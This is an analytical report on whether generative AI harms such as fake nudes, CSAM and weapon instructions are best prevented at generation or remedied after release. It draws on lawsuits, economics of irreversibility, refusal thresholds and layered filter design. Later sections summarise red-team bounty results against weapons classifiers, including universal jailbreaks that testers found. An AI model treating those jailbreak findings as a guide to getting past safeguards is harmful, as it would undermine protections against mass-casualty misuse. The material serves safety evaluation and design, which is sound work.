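# Preventing Irreversible AI Harms at Generation or Remedying Them After Release

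## Irreversible harm and the points where it can be stopped

Generative AI models produce images, video, text and code on request. A small share of those requests are for outputs that do lasting damage, such as a nude picture of a real person who never posed for one, a sexual image of a child, or working instructions for a dangerous weapon. Generation-time prevention stops a harmful output before it exists, for example through a refusal by the model or a filter on prompts or outputs. A downstream remedy acts after the output exists. Platforms block or remove copies, investigators trace the maker, and courts punish the maker or award compensation. The choice between prevention and remedy matters most where nobody can undo the damage, because a late remedy can then do little.

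### From a request to a lawsuit

The news site Indicator has described a New Jersey lawsuit that shows how such a case unfolds. A 14-year-old girl had posted a few photos of herself online, including one taken at the beach. Her complaint alleges that in 2023 a classmate ran the beach photo through ClothOff, an online tool that replaces a clothed body with a naked one. The resulting image kept her face and spread quickly through group chats and social media, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*. At 17, she sued the company behind the tool. Someone could intervene at many points between the boy's upload and a verdict.

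The earliest point is the request. A developer can train the model to refuse, or put a classifier in front of it, which is a second model that scores the prompt for harmfulness and blocks it if the score exceeds a set threshold. Both work only if the developer wants to block harmful requests. ClothOff is a "nudifier", a service for undressing people in photos. The company says that it stops any attempt involving minors or people who have not consented, which is hard to reconcile with the girl's complaint. Developers can also prevent some outputs through their choice of training data. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce naked men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

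Next the model generates the image. An output classifier can inspect it before the user receives it, which still counts as prevention because nobody outside the developer's system has the image yet. The developer can also embed a watermark at this stage, a hidden signal that lets software later recognise where the image came from. A watermark does not prevent harm by itself and helps only if someone later tries to trace the maker.

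Once the boy has saved the file, only downstream measures remain. He sends it to a group chat. Many platforms keep lists of perceptual hashes, short codes computed from an image that stay nearly the same when someone alters it slightly, and can block an upload that matches. But these lists won't include a picture made five minutes ago. A classifier that looks for unknown material might catch it on services whose operators can see what users send. Often they see little. The ten perpetrators interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* mostly shared their fakes by direct message, for instance in private groups on WhatsApp and Messenger.

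Once the recipients forward the image, hash matching can help if someone has put it on a list, and search engines can stop showing the pages that host it. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies around such images into 11 categories, several of which aren't tied to any single image. App stores and advertising platforms bring customers to the nudifiers, and payment processors collect the money. Pressure on those companies may prevent future images but does nothing about one already circulating.

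The victim then has to find out that the images exist, and no safeguard tells her. The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, which helps adults when someone shares or threatens to share their intimate images, received only 63 reports of shared synthetic images in 2025. In *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, Mortimer thinks this figure is far too low to reflect reality, because victims often don't know that such images exist.

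A report of harmful images needs evidence that they exist. *13-year-old girl attacked a boy showing an AI-generated nude image of her* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025) describes a case at a Louisiana middle school where girls learned of such images from other pupils' talk. They went to the guidance counsellor at about seven in the morning. A sheriff's deputy searched social media but found nothing, because the pictures were being shared on Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after they are viewed. The principal doubted that the pictures existed. When a 13-year-old victim saw a boy showing them to a friend on the school bus that afternoon, she hit him, and the school expelled her.

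The law offers some support for removal when a victim can identify a post. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid notice to take down an intimate image and known identical copies, as Harlan, Jo and Crockett explain in *Mapping the Burden*. Platforms have had to comply since May 2026.

Tracing fake images and the people behind them can be easy or close to hopeless. *A teen boy has been removed from school* (Scolforo, 2024) reports that investigators seized a boy's phone after fake nudes of pupils at a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, appeared in a chat room. In the New Jersey case, the girl's lawyer first sued users of the tool, partly to learn which images existed, but the right against self-incrimination got in the way. The complaint against the tool's makers names two people in Belarus and a company in the British Virgin Islands, so even serving the papers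 is difficult.

Punishment and compensation come last. Scolforo (2026) reported in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* that two boys in Lancaster admitted making about 350 images of at least 59 girls. The judge gave each boy six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, and ordered $12,000 in restitution for the victims' counselling, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. Even if each boy owes the full sum, the restitution comes to about $400 per girl. Families have also sued the school and several unnamed AI companies in federal court, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

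### Degrees of irreversibility

Card fraud, by contrast, is a harm that a bank can put right. When a cardholder reports that a thief has used a stolen card number, the bank credits the account. The refund fully replaces the stolen money, so the cardholder loses only some time and needs a new card. A harm is more irreversible the less it resembles this case, and a fake nude differs from it in more than one way.

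People can delete the copies of a released image that they find, but nobody has a list of every copy, so nobody can confirm that all of them are gone. Generative AI makes this worse because the tool and the original photo also survive. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that people can regenerate a synthetic intimate image, modify it and post it again after a platform has removed it. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), offenders also use AI to make new images in the likeness of children whose old abuse images are already on hash lists, and the old hashes do not cover the new images.

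Taking the picture down reduces the number of people who will see it later, but does nothing about those who already have, such as the class that saw it before lunch.

Knowledge is even harder to take back. Someone who has understood working instructions for a weapon still knows them after the text is deleted, and can pass them on in different words. But instructions injure nobody until someone acts on them, so the police, or a supplier who refuses a suspicious order, may have weeks or months to intervene. There is no such delay with an intimate image of a student, which starts to do harm when the first classmate opens it, if not before.

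Some injuries can be compensated with money but not undone. The Louisiana girl spent more than ten weeks out of her school, needed therapy for depression and anxiety, and missed the basketball tryouts. A court could award her money for each of these harms, but it could not give her back the autumn she lost.

The recoverable share, r, is the fraction of a harm that remedies can still prevent or undo after release. If H is the harm that would follow with no remedy, the remedies leave (1 − r) × H. For the refunded card payment, r is close to 1. For a method that a determined attacker has already learned, it may be close to 0, and for an intimate image it depends heavily on how soon somebody acts.

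It is easy to confuse r with a removal rate. Suppose that 50 people would ever see a certain picture and that 45 of them see it on the first day. A platform that deletes it on the second day has removed 100 percent of the posts and prevented 10 percent of the views. (Views are not the whole of the harm either. The victim may sleep better knowing that the post is gone, and that belongs in r too.)

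### Three kinds of harm and the remedies for each

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Some researchers use a separate name for synthetic images, but this report follows *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) in using NCII for both. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual imagery of children, including AI-made imagery where the law covers it. A fake nude of a 14-year-old is both NCII and CSAM, which is why the Lancaster boys faced 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children.

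The overlap is growing. Report Remove, a British service, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

Dangerous technical knowledge is information that would give real help to someone trying to build a weapon capable of mass harm. It depicts no one, so no identifiable victim can send a notice, and if it ever harms anyone, they will probably have had no part in the exchange.

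| Remedy after release | NCII | CSAM | Dangerous technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking known copies | Platforms can match uploads against hashes that victims submit | Platforms can match uploads against lists of known abuse images | Of little use, since anyone can reword a text |
| Notice and removal | Usually starts with the victim's own report | Hotlines and web crawlers search for images and notify hosts | A host can delete a post, but readers keep the method |
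| Tracing the maker | Watermarks, seized phones, account records | Watermarks, seized phones, account records | Account records, if the developer keeps them |
| Punishment and compensation | Criminal charges, restitution, civil suits | Criminal charges, restitution, civil suits | Prosecution of an attacker or plotter; no payment restores a life |

The material in the first two columns has differed in legal status, which affects what authorities can do about it. Mortimer explains that British authorities could hide CSAM from view even when a foreign host refused to delete it, but NCII of adults lacked the legal status that allowed this. Parliament has since passed amendments that require NCII to be hashed and a register of confirmed images to be kept.

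### What victims live with afterwards

Platforms have removed more than 90 percent of the roughly 450,000 images that the Revenge Porn Helpline has reported since 2015, which looks like a high r. But Mortimer adds that any image that remains continues to cause distress, because the victim does not know whether people are still viewing, downloading or sharing it. Among 4,390 direct contacts in 2025, the helpline logged 225 reports of worsening mental health conditions, 50 of suicidal thoughts and 36 of disruption at work. These case records also cover blackmail and authentic images, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate for victims of AI fakes.

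The largest surveys concern people whose abusers recorded them as children. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Experiences of child sexual abuse material survivors* draws on 281 survivors, not all of whom answered every question. Of the 135 who said whether they worried about being recognised from the imagery, 100 did. Someone had recognised 82 of the respondents, and 78 of them then suffered further harassment or abuse. In the Centre's earlier survey of 150 survivors, published in *First of its Kind Data on the Role of the Internet* (2017), almost 70 percent had the same worry and 85 percent expected to need therapy in the future.

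These people had been abused on camera, in many cases for years, and a survey of this design cannot separate the effect of the images from the effect of the abuse itself. The figures on recognition are less affected by this problem, because strangers can recognise a victim from a recording only if a recording exists.

Research on mental health supports the same conclusion but has the same weakness. Forrester Fellowes, Kloess and Gladden (2026), in *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors*, reviewed 18 studies of child sexual abuse with an online element and identified the permanence of images as a distinct theme, linked to constant vigilance. They also cite work linking awareness of such material to more post-traumatic stress than undocumented abuse causes. However, eight of the nine purely quantitative studies measured people only once, which makes cause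 and effect hard to establish.

Interviews with victims help explain why the distress lasts. Those interviewed for *All of Me Is Completely Different* described the existence of pictures as a kind of ticking bomb, and some felt this way even though nobody had spread the pictures. One deleted her Facebook profile for fear that a picture would turn up there. *Addressing the mental health needs of victims-survivors of technology-assisted child sexual abuse* reports that news of an arrest for possessing CSAM made victims wonder whether their own images were in the collection. Most of the adult survivors interviewed for *Understanding the prolonged impact of online sexual abuse occurring in childhood* described effects on their longer-term mental health.

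The limited direct evidence mostly suggests that pictures of things that never happened cause similar harm. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been victims of sexualised deepfakes, and 10 perpetrators. The victims described anxiety, shame and damaged relationships much like those of people whose real images had leaked. One traced her anxiety to "the constant potential for something like that being shared". Unlike victims of real leaks, they also had to persuade other people that the picture was false. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, but the girls in Lancaster told the court much the same about never knowing when the pictures might surface.

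If the fear comes from copies that nobody can account for, even a perfect takedown leaves some of it in place, because the victim cannot check that it was perfect. In that case, r for intimate images stays below 1, however fast the platforms become. The size of r has to be measured, and it will differ for a fake nude in a school chat, an abuse image that has circulated for a decade and a weapon recipe. The harm that removal cannot undo also has to be weighed against the drawbacks of prevention, above all false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks lawful and harmless requests, and against the chance that a refused user opens another tool.

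## The economic and legal case for acting before the harm

Economists and lawyers debated permanent damage long before generative AI, mostly in disputes over wild land, polluting factories and dangerous businesses. Their arguments tend to favour acting early when a harm is irreversible. But each argument depends on certain conditions, and generated content meets some of these better than others.

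### The value of waiting to learn

Suppose a government must decide whether to develop a wilderness without knowing how much later generations will value it. It can still build later if it waits, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it has built. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that building therefore gives up both the wilderness and the chance to decide later with better information. They concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent. The economist Claude Henry published much the same argument that year.

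In an example with invented numbers, a developer has built a tool that edits photos of real people, and honest users would gain a benefit worth 10 from it in each of two months. There is a 10 percent chance that people will abuse it on a large scale. If they do, they will cause permanent harm worth 150 in the first month, and the developer will then close the tool. Tests during the first month will show whether the tool is safe, even if the developer has not yet released it.

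| Choice | Tool is safe (90%) | People abuse it (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 20 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 4 |
| Wait a month, then open only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Never open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better than opening the tool now or never opening it, because it gives up 10 in benefit but avoids an expected 15 in harm. A developer who compared only "open" and "never open" would miss this and open the tool, since 4 is more than 0. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the same test for irreversible business projects. A firm should go ahead only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information it would gain by waiting.

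The advantage of waiting shrinks as remedies improve. If remedies can undo a share r of the harm, opening at once is worth 19 − 15(1 − r), which exceeds the value of waiting, 9, when r is above one third.

The example also depends on the developer being able to learn without opening the tool, which is often impossible. If abuse shows up only in real use, the developer learns nothing by waiting a month. It then faces the same uncertainty with only one month of benefit remaining, so it should have opened the tool at once or not at all. A trial with a few hundred users can be a sensible compromise because it provides some information with a fraction of the harm of a full release.

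Economists have also disputed how general the effect is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than most had recognised, but fails when people strongly resist shifting benefits from one period to another.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Someone who must pay for any damage has a reason to prevent it, so the threat of a lawsuit can make people careful without anyone telling them how. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that determine whether this threat is enough or whether an authority should set safety rules in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether those who do harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run. A legal duty to block certain outputs is a safety rule set in advance, and a developer that writes its own refusal policy makes much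 the same choice privately.

Liability works best when the people taking a risk understand it better than any official could. A user who uploads a photo of an adult to make an intimate image knows who is in it, whether she agreed, and what he plans to do with the result, while the developer sees only the photo and the prompt. That difference in knowledge favours liability for these images. With weapons, it tends to favour prevention, because government specialists may know which detail of a procedure is dangerous when a curious user does not.

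A bigger difficulty is that some injurers are judgment proof, meaning they cannot pay the full amount they legally owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage. He can lose only what he has, so he treats the $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

In the model behind this, an injurer chooses a level of care x, measured by its cost. An accident causing a loss L then happens with probability q(x), which falls as care rises. The best level of care minimises x + q(x)L, but a risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + q(x)y and so takes too little care.

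Suppose a $2,000 precaution halves the chance of a $100,000 accident, from 10 to 5 percent. The precaution is well worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. But under strict liability, a man with only $30,000 would skip it, because it would reduce his expected payments by only $1,500. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. The same man would then spend $2,000 to avoid an expected payment of $3,000. If he had only $10,000, he would skip the precaution under either rule.

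Teenagers who use a nudifier have few assets to lose in a lawsuit. A large AI company could pay damages for a great many fake nudes, but not for a pandemic. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A developer whose model helped someone release a pathogen would be in a similar position. Insurance does not necessarily cover the rest. A man with $30,000 who faces a possible $100,000 liability may reasonably buy none, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward losses he would never have had to bear.

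Liability also deters less when some wrongdoers are never sued. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this "disappearing defendant", who escapes the court, from the judgment-proof one, who appears but cannot pay. Both are common with generated images, because victims may not know that a fake exists and a tool's operators may live abroad. If courts reached only one wrongdoer in ten, they would have to award ten times the harm to deter as well as if they reached them all. But a defendant who could not pay the ordinary award could not pay ten times as much, so each problem makes the other worse.

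Lawsuits have lower running costs than filters, because courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, whereas a filter has to check every request. Filters also mistakenly refuse requests from innocent people. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* considers lawsuits more effective for very improbable events, since writing and enforcing rules is slow and expensive, but favours regulation where the companies responsible are too poor to pay damages. These recommendations conflict for a mass-casualty attack, which is very improbable and would bankrupt almost anyone held liable. Ability to pay should probably carry more weight here, because even a cheap lawsuit achieves little if nobody can collect the award.

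Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Instructions for a dangerous weapon easily fit that description. Intimate images are a less obvious case because the user's superior knowledge favors liability, though unpaid damages and absent defendants weigh heavily against it.

### Consent, payment and things not for sale

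So far the argument has treated harm as a cost that somebody ought to pay. But most people would not say that a fake nude becomes acceptable once its maker has paid for it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, offer a way to express the difference. They begin with entitlements, which are the law's decisions about whose interest prevails, such as a factory's interest in polluting or its neighbours' interest in clean air. The law can protect an entitlement in three ways:

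- Under a property rule, nobody may take it unless the holder agrees to sell at a price she accepts.
- Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without asking, provided that he pays a value that a court or another public body sets.
- If it is inalienable, even a willing holder may not sell it.

Liability rules exist because asking permission is sometimes impractical. A driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit, so the law lets him drive and makes him pay if he injures someone. A thief could ask, because he knows what he is about to take and from whom. So could the maker of a fake nude, who has picked out one person's photo. A property rule, which requires consent first, therefore fits adults, since an adult may agree to pose naked or to let someone generate such a picture, and only she may decide this. For children the entitlement has to be inalienable, so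 that a 14-year-old's agreement would not make the picture lawful.

Calabresi and Melamed use this distinction to explain why the law punishes thieves rather than only making them pay for what they took. If a thief owed only the value of the goods, anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by taking first and paying afterwards. Criminal law therefore adds what they call a "kicker", an extra penalty that keeps compensation from working as a price. Without it, the restitution in the Lancaster case would have been a fee of a few hundred dollars per girl. They also write that nobody would presume to weigh the harm of a rape to its victim against the benefit to the rapist.

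Weapon instructions raise a different problem, because the possible victims are strangers and there may be thousands or millions of them. As with driving, nobody could ask them all for consent. But Calabresi and Melamed also discuss a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. They argue that when the sale would hurt so many neighbours that a charge covering the harm would deter any buyer, it is wasteful to set up a system to calculate the charge, and the efficient course is to forbid the sale. That reasoning applies even more strongly to instructions for making a pathogen.

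None of this proves that the developer must do the blocking, since the law protects a house with a property rule without making crowbar manufacturers vet their customers. A better argument for involving the developer comes from another part of the article, which suggests putting costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A developer's filter can cover millions of users, and no school, court or platform is as well placed to prevent the harm. But the developer cannot tell a consenting adult's photo from a stolen one, so a filter that enforces consent will also refuse some people who had it.

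### A threshold for refusing

How many such mistakes are worth making? Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm it would do without any remedy, r the recoverable share, and B the benefit lost when a developer refuses a harmless request. If the developer grants the request, the expected harm left after remedies is p(1 − r)H. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − p)B. It should therefore refuse when

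p(1 − r)H > (1 − p)B,

which is the same as

p > B / (B + (1 − r)H).

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold, which takes the values below when B = 1 and H = 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured B or H on such a scale.

| Recoverable share r | Refuse if p is above | Harmless requests refused per harmful one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 9% | 10 |
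| 0.9 | about 1% | 100 |
| 0.5 | about 0.2% | 500 |
| 0 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |

Good remedies justify a more permissive filter. If platforms could undo 90 percent of the harm, a developer could tolerate about ten times as much risk per request as it could if they undid none. The tolerable risk rises fastest when remedies are already good. Raising the share of harm undone from 0 to 50 percent only doubles the tolerable risk, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent multiplies that risk by about nine.

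The rule leaves out the abuser's enjoyment, since B counts only the benefit of harmless requests. That agrees with Calabresi and Melamed, but their doubts about pricing bodily integrity also apply to H. A developer has to choose a value for H, even if only through how strict it makes its filter, and that choice can shift the threshold as much as any improvement in remedies.

The rule also assumes that a refusal stops the harm, but some refused users will switch to another tool. If users with harmful aims and other users switch equally often and get what they wanted, refusing prevents less harm and destroys less benefit in the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same. It rises, justifying fewer refusals, only if people with harmful aims are more likely to switch than everyone else. That is quite plausible for someone determined to build a weapon and less so for a bored 14-year-old.

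### The case for relying on remedies

A court or moderator judges a picture that exists and can often hear from the person in it, whereas a filter relies only on a probability of harm. If a developer blocks every request with at least a 0.1 percent chance of harm, it will turn away people who are 99.9 percent likely to be harmless, and clearing them later does not give them what they asked for. Remedies leave lawful uses alone and let developers find cheaper precautions than a regulator would have thought of. American courts also have a constitutional reason to prefer remedies, because the doctrine of prior restraint makes them more suspicious of stopping speech in advance than of punishing it afterwards.

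Remedies also cover harms that an image generator's filter cannot prevent. If a woman's former partner posts a real photograph of her, takedown duties, hash lists and criminal charges can protect her as well as they protect the victim of a fake. They also apply to fakes made with tools that have no filters. A government with a limited budget might well help more people by paying for faster removal than by inspecting filters.

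Refusals can also do irreversible damage. A doctor treating a suspected pesticide poisoning might ask how the chemical acts on the nerves, and a weapons filter could wrongly flag the question as one about nerve agents. If the answer comes too late and the patient dies, an appeal can't undo the harm. The option-value argument and the threshold therefore apply to both answering and refusing. If the benefit at stake is 1,000 instead of 1, a developer with H = 1,000 and r = 0 should refuse only when the request is more likely than not to be harmful.

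This last objection is serious for technical knowledge, where the same fact can save a patient or help a poisoner, but it is much weaker against filters on fake nudes. Someone who is refused a fake nude of a real person nearly always loses very little, and can usually get consent and try elsewhere if the purpose was honest. The point about real photographs is correct but doesn't count against filters, since a developer can refuse requests while platforms remove whatever gets through.

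### Sunstein on precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to delay acting against it. He accepts its mild versions, and in *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) he calls it sensible that regulators need not wait for decisive evidence of harm. He objects to the strong version, which demands caution until someone has established that an activity is safe, and which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry". Precautions carry risks too, so anyone who applied this version consistently would have to forbid both the activity and the precaution. In the case of the poisoned patient, "avoid any chance of irreversible harm" rules out both answering the doctor and refusing to answer.

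In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a narrower rule in its place. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Some options cost too much, however. In the earlier example, the developer gave up 10 in benefit to avoid 15 in expected harm. If the first month's benefit had been 20, waiting would have been a mistake.

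The word "irreversible" is also ambiguous. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. He suggests that people who use the word may mean either that flexibility is valuable while the future is uncertain, or that certain losses are unique and different in kind from others. The first meaning fits a new model whose usefulness to weapon builders is still unknown, because a delay could reveal a good deal. It fits nudifiers poorly, because everyone already knows what they are for and another month of study would not change the decision. The argument against them has to rest on the kind of loss the victim suffers, together with a low r.

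Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends extra precautions against the worst harms on three grounds. People sometimes fail to grasp how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only much later. Finally, uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, differs from risk, where they are known. Uncertainty is a particular problem for the refusal threshold, which needs a value for p. A developer may be able to estimate how often people misuse an image editor, but it has almost no data on how often a chemistry question comes from a future mass murderer.

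Defenders of stronger precaution think Sunstein still trusts cost-benefit analysis too much. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* notes that Sunstein himself had accepted that such analysis might be the wrong tool for irreversible losses. That is a fair warning about false precision, but without any comparison of harms, there is no way to choose between refusing and granting a request when refusing can also do permanent harm, as it can with medical and chemical questions. This problem hardly arises with requests for fake nudes of real people, because almost all of the serious risk lies in granting them.

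## How a generative model is made to refuse

A developer that has decided to refuse requests for fake nudes or weapon instructions still has to pick them out from millions of others. A hosted service runs the model on the company's own computers and lets users reach it through a website or an app. This gives the developer several chances to catch such requests, compared with almost none after the release of an open-weight model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hosted provider can check prompts and outputs when users access the model, whereas a developer who publishes a model can no longer see how it is used once someone has downloaded it.

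### One request, six checks

Suppose a boy uploads a classmate's holiday photo to a hosted image editor and asks it to remove her clothes. A service could check this request at six points, though many services skip some of them.

The first is the account, for which the boy supplies an email address, a date of birth and perhaps a payment card, and the service decides which functions he may use. This fails when the evidence is weak or when he can reach the same functions another way. *Grok'd*, by the British research group Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), gives an example of both. In January 2026 the social network X limited image tools in Grok, the chatbot built by the company xAI, to paying subscribers. Grok's own website still required no login, and where it asked for the user's age, he only had to tick a box.

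Software can then check the photo by comparing it with lists of known abuse images, estimating the person's age, and looking for nudity or a famous face. It blocks the upload or attaches a label, such as "possible minor", for later checks to use. An ordinary holiday photo won't match any list, and age estimates are least reliable for people close to 18. Software also can't tell from the photo whether the person consented, so a cautious service may refuse every sexual edit of a real person.

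A prompt classifier then scores the boy's instruction, ideally together with the photo's label and the earlier conversation. Crude requests are easy to catch. Of about 1,600 requests for abusive Grok images that CIR collected from one hour on X, more than half used similar or repeated wording. CIR searched by keyword, so the sample is probably more repetitive than the traffic as a whole. The classifier misses harmful requests that sound innocent and flags innocent ones that contain alarming words.

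If the prompt passes, the model itself may decline. Developers train chatbots on examples of requests to turn down, so that the model refuses such requests or perhaps offers to change the background instead. The model's response depends on the whole conversation, and this method needs no extra software. But the developer has no threshold to adjust, and the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

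An output classifier then checks the result. With text, it can run while the model is writing and stop the reply halfway. It can catch a nude picture that came from an innocent-sounding prompt, which no check on the prompt could do. Borderline cases are difficult, such as telling swimwear from nudity or a stranger's face from an invented one. An edited photo takes its likeness straight from the upload, but when the model invents a whole picture, Mai and colleagues note, there is no guidance on how closely a face must resemble a real person's to count as hers.

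Finally, the service logs the account, the prompt, the scores and the decision. The log cannot stop a user's first image, but it can prevent later ones if someone reads it and suspends accounts that keep trying. It helps little if the account details are false. CIR argues that billing details make users easier to identify and make it harder for a banned user to come back.

How much a second classifier improves protection depends on whether it catches harmful requests that the first one misses. If each classifier misses 10 percent of harmful requests, only 1 percent get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 percent do when both miss the same requests. A second classifier can also increase false refusals. Two classifiers that each wrongly block 0.5 percent of harmless requests can together block 1 percent.

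### Why most blocked requests can be innocent

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly.

When harmful requests are rare, even a tiny error rate on harmless requests produces many false refusals. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The table shows three settings of an imaginary classifier.

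| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 of 100 | 100 (0.01%) | 44% |
| Medium | 95 of 100 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 9% |
| Low | 99 of 100 | 9,999 (1%) | 1% |

At the low threshold the classifier is right about 99 percent of harmful requests and 99 percent of harmless ones, yet 99 of every 100 people it blocks have done nothing wrong. In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the classifier blocks a share t of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, then the harmful share of everything it blocks is

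πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The result depends heavily on π, the share of requests that are harmful. On a service where one request in 100 is harmful, 91 percent of the people blocked at the medium threshold would be blocked correctly. A filter that works well on a site with many abusers may therefore be a nuisance in a homework app.

Whether a threshold is too strict depends on how many more harmless requests it blocks for each additional harmful one it catches, so a low share doesn't by itself make it wrong. Moving from the high to the medium threshold catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 60 for each harm. If a harmful output does 1,000 times as much damage as a false refusal, as assumed earlier, that is worthwhile unless remedies can undo more than 94 percent of the harm. Moving from medium to low catches four more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless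 ones, or 2,250 for each harm, which is too many even if remedies can undo nothing.

### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed public tests of such filters concern weapons. Both main papers come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, so the company was testing its own product. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the output. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example prompts and replies for each category, other software translated and rephrased them, and the researchers trained the classifiers on the result. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

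The researchers first offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,700 hours, but none of them got the prototype to answer all ten questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product.

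Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version for chemical weapons. They set a limit on false refusals, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within it. They tested it on 5,681 attempts using methods absent from the training data. The model blocked 14 percent on its own and more than 95 percent with the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computing. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists and their students face a disproportionate share of the false refusals.

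In a separate comparison, the researchers replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty programme against models with different safeguards. Only about 16 percent succeeded against a model without safeguards, probably because participants had changed many questions so much that the answers were no longer useful. Trained refusal lowered the figure only to 14 percent. Adding the prompt classifier brought it down to 2 percent, and the output classifier to 0.5 percent. Because people had written these prompts to get past safeguards, the results are weak evidence of how often trained refusal stops someone who simply asks.

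*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate classifiers with checks that score each reply together with its prompt, because a reply can look harmless without knowing what the user asked. The final version works in two stages to reduce computing costs. A simple formula monitors every exchange using numbers that the main model computes anyway, so it needs almost no extra computing. It passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the service refuses only if the combined score is too high. False alarms in the first stage therefore use some extra computing but seldom block a user.

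| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Added computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and no attack got it to answer all eight.

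The saving in computing is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in security is less certain because the final version's score rests on a single discovered flaw. If its flaw rate were the same as the older pair's, testers would have found about four flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and roughly 12 percent of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage version with considerable effort. The refusal rate of 0.05 percent is far below the 0.38 points of 2025, but much closer to the 0.073 percent the company measured when it reran the older design.

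Nobody has reported how many of those refused users were innocent. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, four out of five refusals would be false. That would be a modest burden on users for blocking help with a weapon of mass harm, since the system refuses only one exchange in 2,000.

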